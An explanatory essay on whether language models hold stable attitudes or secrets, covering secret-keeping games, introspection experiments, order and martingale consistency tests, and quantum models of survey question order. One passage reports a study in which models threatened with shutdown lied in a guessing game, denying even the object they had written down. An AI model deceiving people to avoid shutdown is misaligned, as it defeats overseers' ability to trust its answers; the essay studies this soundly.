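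The Decoder's *According to Anthropic language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes a related experiment. Researchers forced a model to output the word "bread" where another answer belonged, then asked whether it had meant to. Usually the model apologised. But if the researchers had first inserted the pattern of activity that stands for bread, the model answered that the word was intentional and gave reasons. The inserted pattern changed a later answer even though it was not recorded in any text.

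Neither experiment shows a model holding a secret of its own, though, because the aquariums came from the instruction and the bread from the researchers. As Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, the text and the weights completely determine the cache's contents, and chance enters only when the program draws tokens. So two runs of the same model with identical text can't contain different secrets. They could both contain the same secret if the text always leads the model to the same number, but then we couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the model looked the number up in the cache or worked it out again.

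A model may well form an attitude, such as an evaluation of a job applicant, while it reads the description and before anyone asks a question. That attitude would be a latent state, and researchers would have to find it in the network's activity because the model's answers would look the same without it.

Reasoning models can keep a secret more simply, by writing it in reasoning that the user doesn't see. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that had to choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal the word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The models passed in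 2–12% of games when the researchers deleted the reasoning after each turn, and in 82–98% when they kept it.

Baldelli and colleagues also observed one case of a model losing its secret word. Gemini 3 shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the summary for its first turn showed that it had chosen GALAXY. When it was asked whether the word contained an A, it said no, because by then it was reasoning about JUNGLE.

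Whether a chatbot can keep a secret therefore depends partly on how the company set it up. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, some of OpenAI's interfaces discard the reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. Reasoning that is kept is a written commitment like any other, except that the user can't read it.

A model can contradict a commitment even when it is written in the context. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), three models played a version of twenty questions in which they had to state their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different candidate. In ordinary games, no model denied every candidate. When the models were told they would be shut down if they lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate, including the object it had written down, in 42%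 of games. Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 27% and GPT-4o in none.

### Building the same answer again

These experiments are good evidence that a model told to think of a number usually doesn't have one unless it writes it down. This doesn't imply that the model can't have values.

Nothing about the game makes 4 a better choice than 9, so a player who has chosen 4 can't work the choice out again and has to remember it. Most other answers can be worked out again. A pocket calculator keeps no record that 7 × 8 is 56, but it gives 56 every time because the same keys operate the same circuits. A model's weights also stay the same between conversations. If they combine the features of a question in a fixed way, the model can construct its answer anew each time and still give the same one. This reproducible construction, which Schwarz described in people who judge a kind neighbour afresh each morning,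 can give a model an attitude without any stored evaluation.

Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that helps show when a model needs memory. Suppose the visible conversation fits two secret words, and the correct answer to the next question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model with access only to the visible conversation has the same probability of answering "yes" whichever word it is supposed to have chosen, so it can't be right in both cases.

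The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always chooses "planet" needs no private memory to avoid contradicting itself, because it can arrive at "planet" again on every turn. Real models lean this way. GPT-OSS-120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python". A weak preference makes for a bad game of Hangman, but a strong enough one would do everything a remembered secret does. If a model has values, they could work the same way.

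A language model can reconstruct an answer when asked and appear to have remembered it. In Huang and colleagues' last experiment, the user tells the model to think of four numbers and then to duplicate, move and remove some of them. One number is set aside early on, and the steps ensure that the last number left matches it, whatever the original four were. The researchers wrote the model's replies for every step but the last, so a reasoning model could invent four numbers at the end and work through the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 gave two matching numbers in all 150 trials, so an observer would think it had been keeping track from the start.

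Some answers will be more reproducible than others, even if the model constructs every answer in the same way. Suppose that wording, earlier questions and other incidental features of the context can move the log-odds of "Yes" by up to 2 in either direction. If a question starts at log-odds of 6, the probability of "Yes" will stay between 0.98 and 0.9997, but if it starts at log-odds of 0.5, the probability could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92. An auditor would probably say that the model has a firm conviction about the first question and no real opinion about the second, although the two differ only in how far they start from even odds.

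So it is more useful to ask which changes of context leave a model's answer the same than whether the model held it beforehand. An auditor learns very little from repeating an identical prompt, and not much more from agreement within one conversation. Shkolnikov's models stuck to an option that had been picked for them at random, simply because it was in the text. Evidence of a disposition has to come from separate conversations that differ in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, a different order of questions or a different task.

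Some changes in context should change a model's answer. A model that approves of a medicine should change its verdict after reading that the medicine causes liver damage, and a model instructed to answer as an American of 1975 isn't unstable for doing so. The change of answer in the hiring example is harder to justify, because the question about Candidate K contained no new facts about Candidate L. The model's judgment of L must have depended on something besides L's record and the job description.

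## Consistency tests that a fixed attitude must pass

A fixed attitude to Candidate L should lead to the same answers whether or not someone has just asked about Candidate K. This prediction assumes that respondents have an answer to each question before anyone asks it, perhaps with some random noise in how they report it, and that asking a question doesn't change them. Together, these two assumptions make up the classical hypothesis, which uses only ordinary probability theory and has testable consequences.

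### One table for both orders

Let *s* stand for everything about a respondent that bears on two yes/no questions, A and B. If asking leaves *s* alone and the noise is new each time, the probability that a respondent answers *a* to A and then *b* to B is

P(a, then b) = Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(b | s)

The sum runs over all possible states, and P(s) is the share of respondents in each. Asking B first swaps the last two factors, which doesn't change the product, so the same table of probabilities must describe both orders.

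Suppose a researcher has a model simulate the residents of a city, with a description of a different person in each prompt. Question A is whether to ban cars from the city centre, and question B is whether to raise parking charges. Every simulated resident gets both orders, in separate conversations. Here is one result that fits the classical hypothesis and one that doesn't:

| Answers to A and B | Passes (either order) | Fails (A first) | Fails (B first) |
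|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Yes to A, No to B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| No to A, Yes to B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| No to both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| **All who say Yes to A** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **All who say Yes to B** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the result that passes, 60% say yes to A and 50% say yes to B, whichever question comes first. In the one that fails, support for B is 50% when B comes first and 70% when it comes second. Equal "yes" rates aren't quite enough to pass, because each of the four combinations also has to be equally common in both orders. (The chance of two different answers is 0.30 in both failing columns, so that result still satisfies a weaker condition, the quantum question equality.)

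The law of total probability gives another way to run the test. It makes the overall probability of a yes to B a weighted average over the answers to A:

P(B yes) = P(A yes) × P(B yes | A yes) + P(A no) × P(B yes | A no)

With A first, the failing result gives 0.60 × 0.833 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70. The test is to compare this with the share of yeses to B among residents who haven't yet heard question A, which is only 0.50. Comparing it with the share of yeses to B in the same column would test nothing, because the formula only adds up two of that column's rows and so the two figures must match.

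The law also applies to probabilities that a model states outright. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses it to test leading models, partly because some proposals for safer AI depend on a model's probability judgments. One such proposal is *Scientist AI*, from the research organisation LawZero. Its predictor can estimate the probability of a statement directly, or average the statement's probability across several possible explanations, weighting each by how likely it estimates that explanation to be. If the two methods disagree, the answer depends on how the question was broken up. LawZero's design includes training against such disagreements, but current models don't receive this training. Earlier research had already found that models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

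When one model answers questions A and B many times from an identical prompt, the classical hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that its answer to B should be independent of its answer to A. People's answers to A and B are correlated largely because people differ, and someone who dislikes cars will tend to say yes to both. But the model's runs all start from the same state, so the sum has only one term and the probability of any pair of answers is P(a) × P(b). If the answers aren't independent, the model must be responding to the text of its first answer.

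A model with a fixed attitude should also give compatible answers to opposite phrasings and make transitive choices, but order tests have the advantage of keeping the wording of every question exactly the same.

### What a failed test refutes

The prediction of a single table needs three premises:

- Each respondent has an answer, or a fixed probability of each answer, before the question.
- Asking the first question doesn't affect the answer to the second.
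- The respondents or runs in the two orders are comparable.

A failed test shows that at least one of these is false, but it doesn't show which.

The third premise matters most in surveys of people, where each person usually gets only one order. As Kang notes, probability theory alone doesn't require two different groups of respondents to agree. Researchers who test a language model can give both orders to the same weights with the same settings. If they can read its probabilities exactly, there is no sampling error. If they instead count answers from 1,000 conversations in each order, the difference between two "yes" rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.022, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

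That leaves the first two premises, and a model with a perfectly good stored attitude can fail because of the second. Suppose training has given a model a fixed tendency to say yes to A with probability 0.80 and to B with probability 0.30. It also has a habit of repeating its last answer, which takes over 40% of the time. When B comes second, the probability of a yes is

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50

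instead of 0.30. The model fails, although its attitude to B is the same as ever and would show up again in a fresh conversation.

The same habit can also go unnoticed. If the model's probability of saying yes were 0.30 for both questions, repeating the first answer would leave the rate for the second at 0.30, and the model would pass. So a pass doesn't prove that asking the first question had no effect.

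Asking a person a question might change their attitude, and researchers can't return the person to their earlier state to check. Asking a model a question can't change its weights, so if its answers vary with the order of the questions, that is no evidence that the weights have lost a disposition or never had one. It does show that the answers depend on something besides the disposition.

The first question can also change what the second one means. After a yes to Candidate K, "Should Candidate L advance?" may read as "Should both advance?" A model with a settled view of L's merits could therefore answer differently than if it were asked about L first.

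*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) shows that failing a consistency test proves little about the process behind the answers. The paper defines a class of theories in which a question reads the respondent's state without changing it, as the classical hypothesis requires. Such theories can't produce order effects. But if a question may also change the state, an ordinary classical theory can reproduce essentially any results from questions asked in sequence. This is because the state can include a record of everything asked and answered so far, and each record can have its own probabilities for the next answer.

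A chatbot's context is a record of this kind. A fixed rule for continuing the text so far is enough to produce any pattern of order effects the chatbot shows.

### When a model reads its own answers

Another way to test for a fixed attitude is to repeat one question within a conversation, so that the model reads its own earlier answers. Suppose a model first says yes with probability 0.6. After its own yes the probability rises to 0.8, and after its own no it falls to 0.4. The average probability of a yes the second time is

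0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

The model has learned nothing in between except what it wrote itself, and yet it has drifted towards yes.

A sequence of probabilities is a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one. Individual changes can be large as long as their probability-weighted average is zero. If the probability in the example had fallen to 0.3 after a no, the average would have been 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, and the model would have passed.

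A related condition, exchangeability, requires a sequence of answers to have the same probability in any order, so that "yes, no" is as likely as "no, yes". In the drifting example, "yes, no" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "no, yes" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the probability of "yes" after a "no" falls to 0.3 instead, both are 0.12. For two yes/no answers, exchangeability and the martingale property are equivalent. For longer sequences exchangeability is stricter, so failing a martingale test rules it out, but passing one doesn't establish it.

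Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of answers behaves exactly as if someone had fixed a hidden probability at the start and then drawn each answer independently with that probability. Exchangeability matters here because a fixed attitude with noise around it would produce answers in this way.

A sequence can behave as if it had a fixed hidden probability without having one, though. Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black balls, and each ball drawn at random is returned along with five more of the same colour. The chance of white starts at 0.6, then becomes 0.8 after a white ball or 0.3 after a black one, as in the example that passes. The colours drawn form an exchangeable sequence, but nobody fixed a hidden probability at the start, and the chances change only because of earlier draws. A model could construct an attitude out of its own answers in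 the same way and pass every test of this kind.

### Coin flips and quiz questions

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first martingale tests on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In the simplest test, they showed a model 50 zeros and ones, generated like coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of a one, and let it continue the sequence. The order of coin flips carries no information, so the model should give a one the same probability, on average, at every later position. Falck and colleagues compared the models with a standard Bayesian learner, which starts with no information about the coin's bias and updates on each flip. They counted results outside the learner's 95% range as failures.

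Most models stayed within the range over the next 25 values, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over the next 100, models failed more often. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve instead, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on invented patient records, in which having a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7.

Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change in response to its own output. They caution against reading too much into the longer sequences, since a model may have a small chance of going off task at every step, and these chances add up. If the chance were 1% per step, the chance of at least one slip would be 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest version of the older GPT-3. This may be due to instruction tuning,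 which would make the result relevant to chatbots.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test from coin flips to multiple-choice questions about common sense, school science and general knowledge. They told a model to write a long list of answers to one question, drawing each answer at random according to the probability it assigned to each option and ignoring its earlier answers. At every step they recorded the exact probabilities of the options. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would pass, because its probabilities would never change.

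In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They also drifted early in OLMo-3-7B and the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced the drift by putting a few "seed" answers at the top of the list. They collected these in separate conversations, where the model answered the question once in the normal way.

Kim and colleagues interpret the early drift as a warm-up. On their account, the model has a coherent belief but can't reach it straight away. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this hard to accept for the lists without seeds:

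| Percentage correct | List, no seeds | List, five seeds | One direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 62.6 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 46.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 |

The percentages for lists come from the distribution of answers over a long list. If the unseeded lists had settled on a belief the model already held, they should be about as accurate as one direct answer. Instead they are 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate. The instructions may partly explain the gap, since they include examples of mixed lists and could encourage the model to vary its answers even when it has no doubt.

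The later stability is also weak evidence of a belief that was there from the start. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model uses the list of past answers to set how varied its answers should be, and that the probabilities settle once the list is long enough. If so, the text keeps the answers steady, much as a written choice did in Shkolnikov's experiments. Training can also produce coherence. When Kim and colleagues trained the two smaller models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, the drift shrank considerably. They warn that their method stabilises a model's answers whether or not those answers are correct.

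### Is the man the doctor?

Both of those tests repeat one kind of question. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) varied the order of different questions in a test of gender stereotypes, a topic closer to values. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. They also asked the models to estimate what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The percentage questions came first in half of the 420 conversations with each model and last in the other half.

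Claude's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 50% when that question came first and 71% when it came after the questions about surgery. Claude received no new information about the two people between the questions, and it supplied the percentages itself. GPT-4o's median was 73% when the question came first and 70% when it came after the surgery questions. In an earlier study, people's estimates on the same questions rose from 70% to 75%.

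In a second study, the man and the woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. This time question order affected GPT-4o more than Claude. GPT-4o's median estimate that the man was the pilot rose from 80% to 95% when it had first estimated how many pilots and flight attendants talk to air traffic control. Claude's fell from 95% to 93%, and the human median was 80% in both orders. An auditor who had tested the two models only on doctors would therefore have been wrong about which was more sensitive to order in this study.

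These results contradict the classical hypothesis, but they don't show which premise failed. Claude may have had no estimate until someone asked. Or its training may have given it a fairly stable estimate along with a reluctance to guess someone's job from their sex, and a few questions about surgeons may have overcome that reluctance. An answer of exactly 50% looks more like declining to guess than an estimate, which makes the second explanation plausible.

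The second study also included a moral judgment. After some unrelated trivia, the models read about Person X, who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The order of the earlier questions hardly affected the ratings, but this is weak evidence that the models' values are steadier than their estimates. Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 96% of conversations, so its ratings had almost no room to fall. GPT-4o's median was 2 in both orders. The trivia may also have weakened any effect of the earlier questions.

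(Vitali and Banaji call the models hypocritical, because they used statistics about men and women themselves and then condemned Person X for doing so. The accuracy ratings, at least, have a simpler explanation. In the hospital study, both models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, man or woman, and Person X is just wrong.)

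### From facts to values

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts or made-up data, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The most useful lesson for values is that drift on a question about euthanasia or taxes would not show that a model had no disposition on the matter. Llama-3.1-8B drifts when it has to list its answers to the common-sense questions, but it answers 78% of them correctly in separate conversations, so its weights must contain something that favours the right answers.

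It is less clear whether models would drift more or less on values than on facts. Much of the training text agrees on the correct answer to a factual question, which should keep a model's answers more stable than they would be on a question where people disagree. But developers train chatbots to respond to some moral questions in a particular way, and the resulting answers may be as close to unanimous as Claude's ratings of Person X. Researchers have to measure drift for each kind of question.

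Consistency tests of a model's values are mathematically possible. Kim and colleagues checked only whether a model's probabilities agreed with each other over time, which makes sense for any question with a fixed set of answers, including one about values. Falck and colleagues compared models with a learner that updates correctly on known data, and there is no such standard for values.

*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to values. It tests whether a model's belief before it reasons about a question predicts which way that belief will move. For a rational reasoner, the average change should be zero from any starting point. If a model that starts at 80% usually ends up higher, and one that starts at 20% usually ends up lower, its reasoning tends to reinforce what it already believed, which *Martingale Score* calls belief entrenchment. The questions include value-laden ones from r/ChangeMyView,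 an internet forum where people post opinions they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them. This tests whether the model reasons fairly, though, and a model could fail it because it has a firm attitude that it keeps defending.

Order tests on two different value questions are also hard to interpret, because the first answer can be a good reason for the second, whereas coin flips are exchangeable by design. In the Cold War experiment on reporters, for example, fairness was a reason to treat both countries alike. A model that changes its second answer for such a reason fails the classical test, but it might still be applying the same principle everywhere. Repeating the same question avoids this problem, because having just said yes is no reason to think that yes is right.

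## The quantum question equality and the human survey evidence

In September 1997, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether they generally thought that Bill Clinton, then the president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half the sample heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. When a question came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 68% said yes about Gore. When it came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so Gore's lead shrank from 18 points to 3.

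No single table of probabilities fits both halves of this poll, which means that it contradicts the classical hypothesis. Yet one figure hardly moved. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, set out how often each pair of answers occurred (the figures are rounded):

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 |
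| Yes to Clinton, No to Gore | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| No to Clinton, Yes to Gore | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| **All who say Yes to Clinton** | 0.535 | 0.588 |
| **All who say Yes to Gore** | 0.667 | 0.762 |
| **Two different answers** | 0.221 | 0.225 |

About 22% of people gave two different answers, whichever politician came first.

The "yes" rates in this table are higher than the ones Gallup published. Wang and Busemeyer left out 62 people in each half, about one in eight, who didn't answer yes or no to both questions, whereas Gallup's percentages include them. Anyone who set Gallup's 50% for Clinton beside the table's 0.588 would exaggerate the order effect. Within the table, Clinton gains about 5 points from coming second and Gore loses about 9. (Some of the people left out probably had no attitude to one of the politicians, so the comparison may miss the very people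 whose attitudes are most in doubt.)

The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, requires the bottom row to be the same in both orders. For any two yes/no questions A and B,

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

The QQ imbalance, q, is the left side minus the right side. For Clinton and Gore it is −0.003.

This condition is much weaker than the classical one. People can move freely between "yes to both" and "no to both", as they seem to have done in the Clinton–Gore poll, without changing q.

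### Four kinds of order effect

Clinton's rating rose in second place and Gore's fell. Other pairs of questions behave differently, and David Moore of Gallup distinguished four types of order effect in 2002. In a consistency effect, the gap between the two "yes" rates narrows when the questions come second. In a contrast effect, it widens. Both rates rise in an additive effect, and both fall in a subtractive one. Moore illustrated each type with a Gallup poll, and Wang and Busemeyer calculated q for all four:

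| Type | Questions | "Yes" when first | "Yes" when second | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? Is Gore? | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.59, 0.67 | −0.003 |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | 0.48, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.71 | −0.003 |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? Do many black people dislike white people? | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.56 | −0.019 |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? Should Joe Jackson? | 0.66, 0.48 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.151 |

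The "yes" rates change in four different ways, but q stays close to zero in three of the polls. Wang and Busemeyer derived the prediction that q would be zero from a model of how people answer questions, not by searching the data for regularities.

### A vector and two pairs of axes

The model uses the probability rules of quantum theory but doesn't assume that anything quantum happens in the brain. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe quantum theory as a set of formal tools for psychology, which are mostly geometric, and leave aside whether the brain is a quantum computer.

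The quantum model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1 in a plane, called the belief vector. The Clinton question has two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". The Gore question has its own pair, which is the Clinton pair rotated by some angle. A perpendicular from the arrow's tip to an answer's axis marks off the arrow's projection on that axis, and the squared length of the projection is the probability of that answer. Because the arrow has length 1, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem.

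Answering then changes the arrow. If the person says yes about Clinton, the belief vector becomes an arrow of length 1 along the Clinton "yes" axis, and the person answers the Gore question from there. This is the projective model. In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the Gore axes are at 45° to the Clinton axes and the belief vector starts close to the "yes" axis for Gore:

- If the Clinton question comes first, the projection onto "yes" has length 0.837, and the probability of "yes" is 0.837² = 0.70.
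- If the Gore question comes first, the projection has length 0.979, and the probability of "yes" is 0.96.
- After either answer to the first question, the vector is at 45° to both axes of the second, so the probability of "yes" is 0.50.

Gore's rate falls from 0.96 to 0.50 when the Gore question comes second, which is a large order effect. But the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50 with Clinton first, and 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50 with Gore first. q is therefore exactly zero, so a small q does not show that order effects are small.

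Two axes on paper are the simplest case. In general, the vector can have any number of dimensions, and an answer can correspond to a plane or larger subspace instead of a line. Wang and Busemeyer call two questions compatible if they share the same axes. The order of asking compatible questions makes no difference, so order effects can arise only when the questions are incompatible.

### Why the two orders must agree

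The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let A be the projection onto the "yes" subspace for question A, and let B be the projection for question B. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. If I is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, then I − A projects onto the "no" subspace for question A.

Someone with belief vector S who says yes to A and then no to B has had S projected by A and then by I − B. The probability of this pair of answers is the squared length of the result, (I − B)AS. Projections have the property that this squared length equals the inner product of S with A(I − B)A S, so A(I − B)A is the operator for "yes, then no". Multiplying out gives

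"yes, then no": A(I − B)A = A − ABA

"no, then yes": (I − A)B(I − A) = B − AB − BA + ABA

The operator for "different answers" is the sum of the two:

A + B − AB − BA

AB and BA are generally different operations, but the sum A + B − AB − BA contains both, so swapping A and B leaves it unchanged. The probability of giving different answers to the two questions therefore can't depend on which is asked first. The operator for two yes answers, ABA, does depend on the order, but it cancels out of the sum.

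Because the sum equals (A − B)², the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is the squared distance between the tips of the original vector's projections onto the two "yes" subspaces. This distance is the same whichever question comes first, so the probability is too.

The proof holds for any number of dimensions, any angle between the axes and any starting vector. Since q is zero for each person, it is also zero for a population in which everyone has a different vector and different axes. This is an unusually strong prediction for psychology, because no setting in the model can be adjusted to fit data where q isn't zero.

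The original derivation was longer, and Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* says it left unclear which feature of quantum theory produces the result, and therefore what the result can teach us about cognition. It also says the equality is very unlikely to extend to three or more questions, or to questions with more than two answers. A researcher with a ten-item questionnaire therefore has to test the equality on one pair of questions at a time.

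### Seventy national surveys

Real samples never give a q of exactly zero, so Wang and Busemeyer compared each q with the error expected from sampling. If a share p of people give different answers, and the two orders have n₁ and n₂ respondents, the standard error of q is

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The standard error for the Clinton and Gore poll is about 0.028, so the observed q of −0.003 is about a tenth of a standard error from zero. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. The contrast and additive polls are also well within that limit.

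Wang and Busemeyer also ran two laboratory experiments, one on racial hostility and the other on affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. The values of q were 0.076 and 0.043, and neither differed significantly from zero. With only 224 people in each experiment, though, the tests would often have missed an imbalance of 0.1.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on much more data in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. Sixty-six of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and the rest from Gallup. The researchers report strong support for the equality.

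Busemeyer and Wang later plotted the 70 surveys on one graph. For each survey, they compared the effect of order on "yes to A, no to B" with its effect on "no to A, yes to B". If the equality holds, any rise in one must equal the fall in the other, so the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1, apart from sampling error. The correlation was −0.82. They also report that traditional models of anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their first judgment and adjust it too little, fail to explain the order effects in these surveys.

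This is good evidence that q is usually small when Americans answer pairs of survey questions, but 41 of the 70 surveys used one of just two pairs. According to the list of questions in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016), 26 surveys asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. A survey with no order effect also satisfies the equality automatically, so it adds no evidence for the quantum model.

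Results outside opinion polling are more mixed. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, people judged documents found by a search query, for example on whether they were on topic or understandable. The equality held for two of the four queries that showed order effects, those on treatments for arthritis and causes of global warming, and failed for the other two. The study leaves open whether the failures were due to its small samples or to the model.

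### The baseball exception

The Hall of Fame poll clearly violates the quantum question equality. When the question about Pete Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers about the two players, compared with 19% when the question about Joe Jackson came first. The difference, q, is 0.151, which is more than five standard errors from zero.

Wang and Busemeyer say their model should fail for the questions about Rose and Jackson. The proof assumes that only the first question and its answer affect the second answer. But many respondents knew little about the players, so the interviewers gave some background before each question. They explained that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. People who had just judged Rose therefore learned something new before they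 judged Jackson.

The explanation is reasonable, and extra information could break the equality. But Moore had published the poll a decade before Wang and Busemeyer published their model, so they hardly predicted the result in the usual sense. The account of background information also doesn't match Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), which reports that the equality failed, as expected, in a survey with a third question between the other two.

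*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) doesn't set the baseball poll aside. It builds a more general model that fits both that poll and the Clinton–Gore poll exactly. The model has more adjustable parameters, so the fit alone doesn't show that the background information was harmless. A new poll that asked about two well-known players without giving any background could help settle the matter. The only subtractive effect among Moore's examples is also the only one that breaks the equality.

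### From the equality to constructed attitudes

If the exception is harmless and the equality holds for ordinary pairs of questions, we can take seriously the conclusion in Wang and Busemeyer's *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (2015) that asking a question creates an attitude instead of recording an existing one. Schwarz argued much the same on other grounds. In the projective model, someone who has just said yes about Clinton has a belief vector on the Clinton "yes" axis. If the Gore axes are at an angle to it, that person can't be certain about Gore at the same moment. Before either question, the person may have had no definite answer to one or both.

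They also suggest that someone with a lot of experience of a pair of topics may learn to think about them together, using shared axes, and so be able to hold both answers at once. The order effects should then disappear. In support, they cite field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 American presidential elections, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as election day approached. But someone who thinks attitudes are stored would expect the same result, since a campaign gives people months to form opinions and practise expressing them.

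The equality is supposed to be more specific evidence than this, because it comes from a model in which attitudes are indefinite. That argument works only if models with definite, stable attitudes don't also satisfy the equality.

### Repeating the first answer

One of the simplest models with stable attitudes satisfies the quantum question equality. Suppose a person has fixed probabilities *a* and *b* of saying yes to questions A and B. With probability *r*, the person repeats their first answer when asked the second question, a habit that can make a stored attitude fail the classical test. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if it had come first. The repetition is symmetric because the person is equally likely to repeat a "yes" and a "no".

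Two answers can differ only if the person doesn't repeat, so with A first

P(different answers) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, and q is therefore always zero. Take a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and r = 0.3. The probability of different answers is 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.35 in both orders. Yet the "yes" rates move when the questions come second:

- For A, the rate rises from 0.50 to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.
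- For B, it falls from 0.70 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

The less popular option gains and the more popular one loses, just as Clinton gained and Gore lost. The process uses only ordinary probability, and the person's underlying tendencies never change. So a q of zero doesn't show that anyone constructed an attitude, even when there is also a clear order effect.

Repetition doesn't always pass the test. Suppose the person repeats a "yes" with probability 0.4 and a "no" with probability 0.2. With A first, the probability of different answers is

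0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.37

With B first, it is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.33

Now q is 0.04. In general, q equals (b − a) times the difference between the two repetition probabilities, so it is zero when the two questions are equally popular, however much those probabilities differ. A q of 0.04 is hard to detect. In a survey of 1,000 people, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the test would fail to detect the imbalance roughly three times in four. A single survey that passes therefore doesn't rule out a moderate bias towards repeating "yes". Seventy surveys together are much more informative, but only if the bias and the gap in popularity tend to push q in the same direction across surveys.

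Defenders of the quantum model can fairly reply that symmetric repetition makes the wrong prediction for Moore's contrast poll. It implies that each shift is proportional to the gap between the two questions, with A moving by r(b − a) and B by the same amount in the opposite direction. Gingrich, the less popular option, should therefore have gained in second place, but his rate fell from 0.48 to 0.41, while Dole's rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

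That counts against a version in which everybody repeats at the same rate, but people may repeat at different rates. If those who repeat themselves most prefer the less popular option, the gap can widen, which would produce a contrast effect. Symmetric repetition can't fully explain Moore's additive example, a poll on racial hostility in which both rates rose, one by about 12 points and the other by about 10. For every person who follows symmetric repetition, the shifts in A and B cancel out, so they must also cancel out in any mixture of such people.

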